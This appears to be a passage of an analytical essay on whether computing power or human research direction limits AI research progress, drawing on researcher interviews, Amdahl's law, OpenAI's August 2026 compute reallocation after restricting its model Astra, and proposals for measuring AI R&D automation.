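The overall speeds are for ten years' worth of normal progress, except that Researcher 2 considered five years and Researcher 3 considered 60. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth to go ten times as fast and the speed-up to fade after that. Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time.

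By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times as much labour implies that something other than labour accounts for roughly 5 to 50 per cent of the time research now takes. Most of the five interviewees thought this was the running time of experiments. The imaginary copies direct research as well as carrying it out, so the scenario removes the shortage of human attention. The interviews are therefore evidence that computing power would be the limit if direction were plentiful. They don't show whether computing power or human attention is the tighter limit while a few hundred people do all the directing.

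The researchers also disagreed about the ceiling. One argued that skill at choosing experiments has an upper limit, because results are noisy, and that many people are already good at it. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which a few are worth far more than the rest, so better choices could greatly improve results. Someone also suggested that executives are a bottleneck for information in large companies. The interviewers spoke to five people from among their own contacts, before coding agents existed in their present form, so the range of opinion is more informative than any average.

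More recent evidence also suggests that computing power is scarcer than experiments to run on it. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra after signs that it might have dangerous hacking skills. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved other experiments onto the freed capacity and made up about 85 per cent of the drop. If the company had been short of experiments that someone thought worth running, more of that capacity would have gone unused.

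But chips can stay busy even when people direct the research badly, because mediocre experiments can occupy them as fully as excellent ones. In the forecasters' simple equation, doubling either research taste or the number of experiments doubles progress, so neither limits progress more than the other in any absolute sense. Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier is in effect a conversion rate between the two.

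A company can get more computing power by buying chips, though slowly and at great expense. It can hire more good research directors only until it runs out of them, and if human ability to direct research has a ceiling, it can't hire anyone above that ceiling at any salary. On present evidence, computing power probably has more effect on the pace of research from year to year, while human judgment affects how much the company learns from the computing power it has.

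Growth in computing power will put more strain on the people who direct research. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. If that number doubled every year, a researcher who spends an hour thinking about each experiment today would have less than four minutes for each after four years. She could run larger experiments instead of more of them, or let AI make the smaller decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not capture how far the automation of AI research has gone. They propose that companies track measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. A company that also recorded how long its researchers spent on each decision, and how the experiments turned out, could find out how much worse people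 direct research when they have to hurry.
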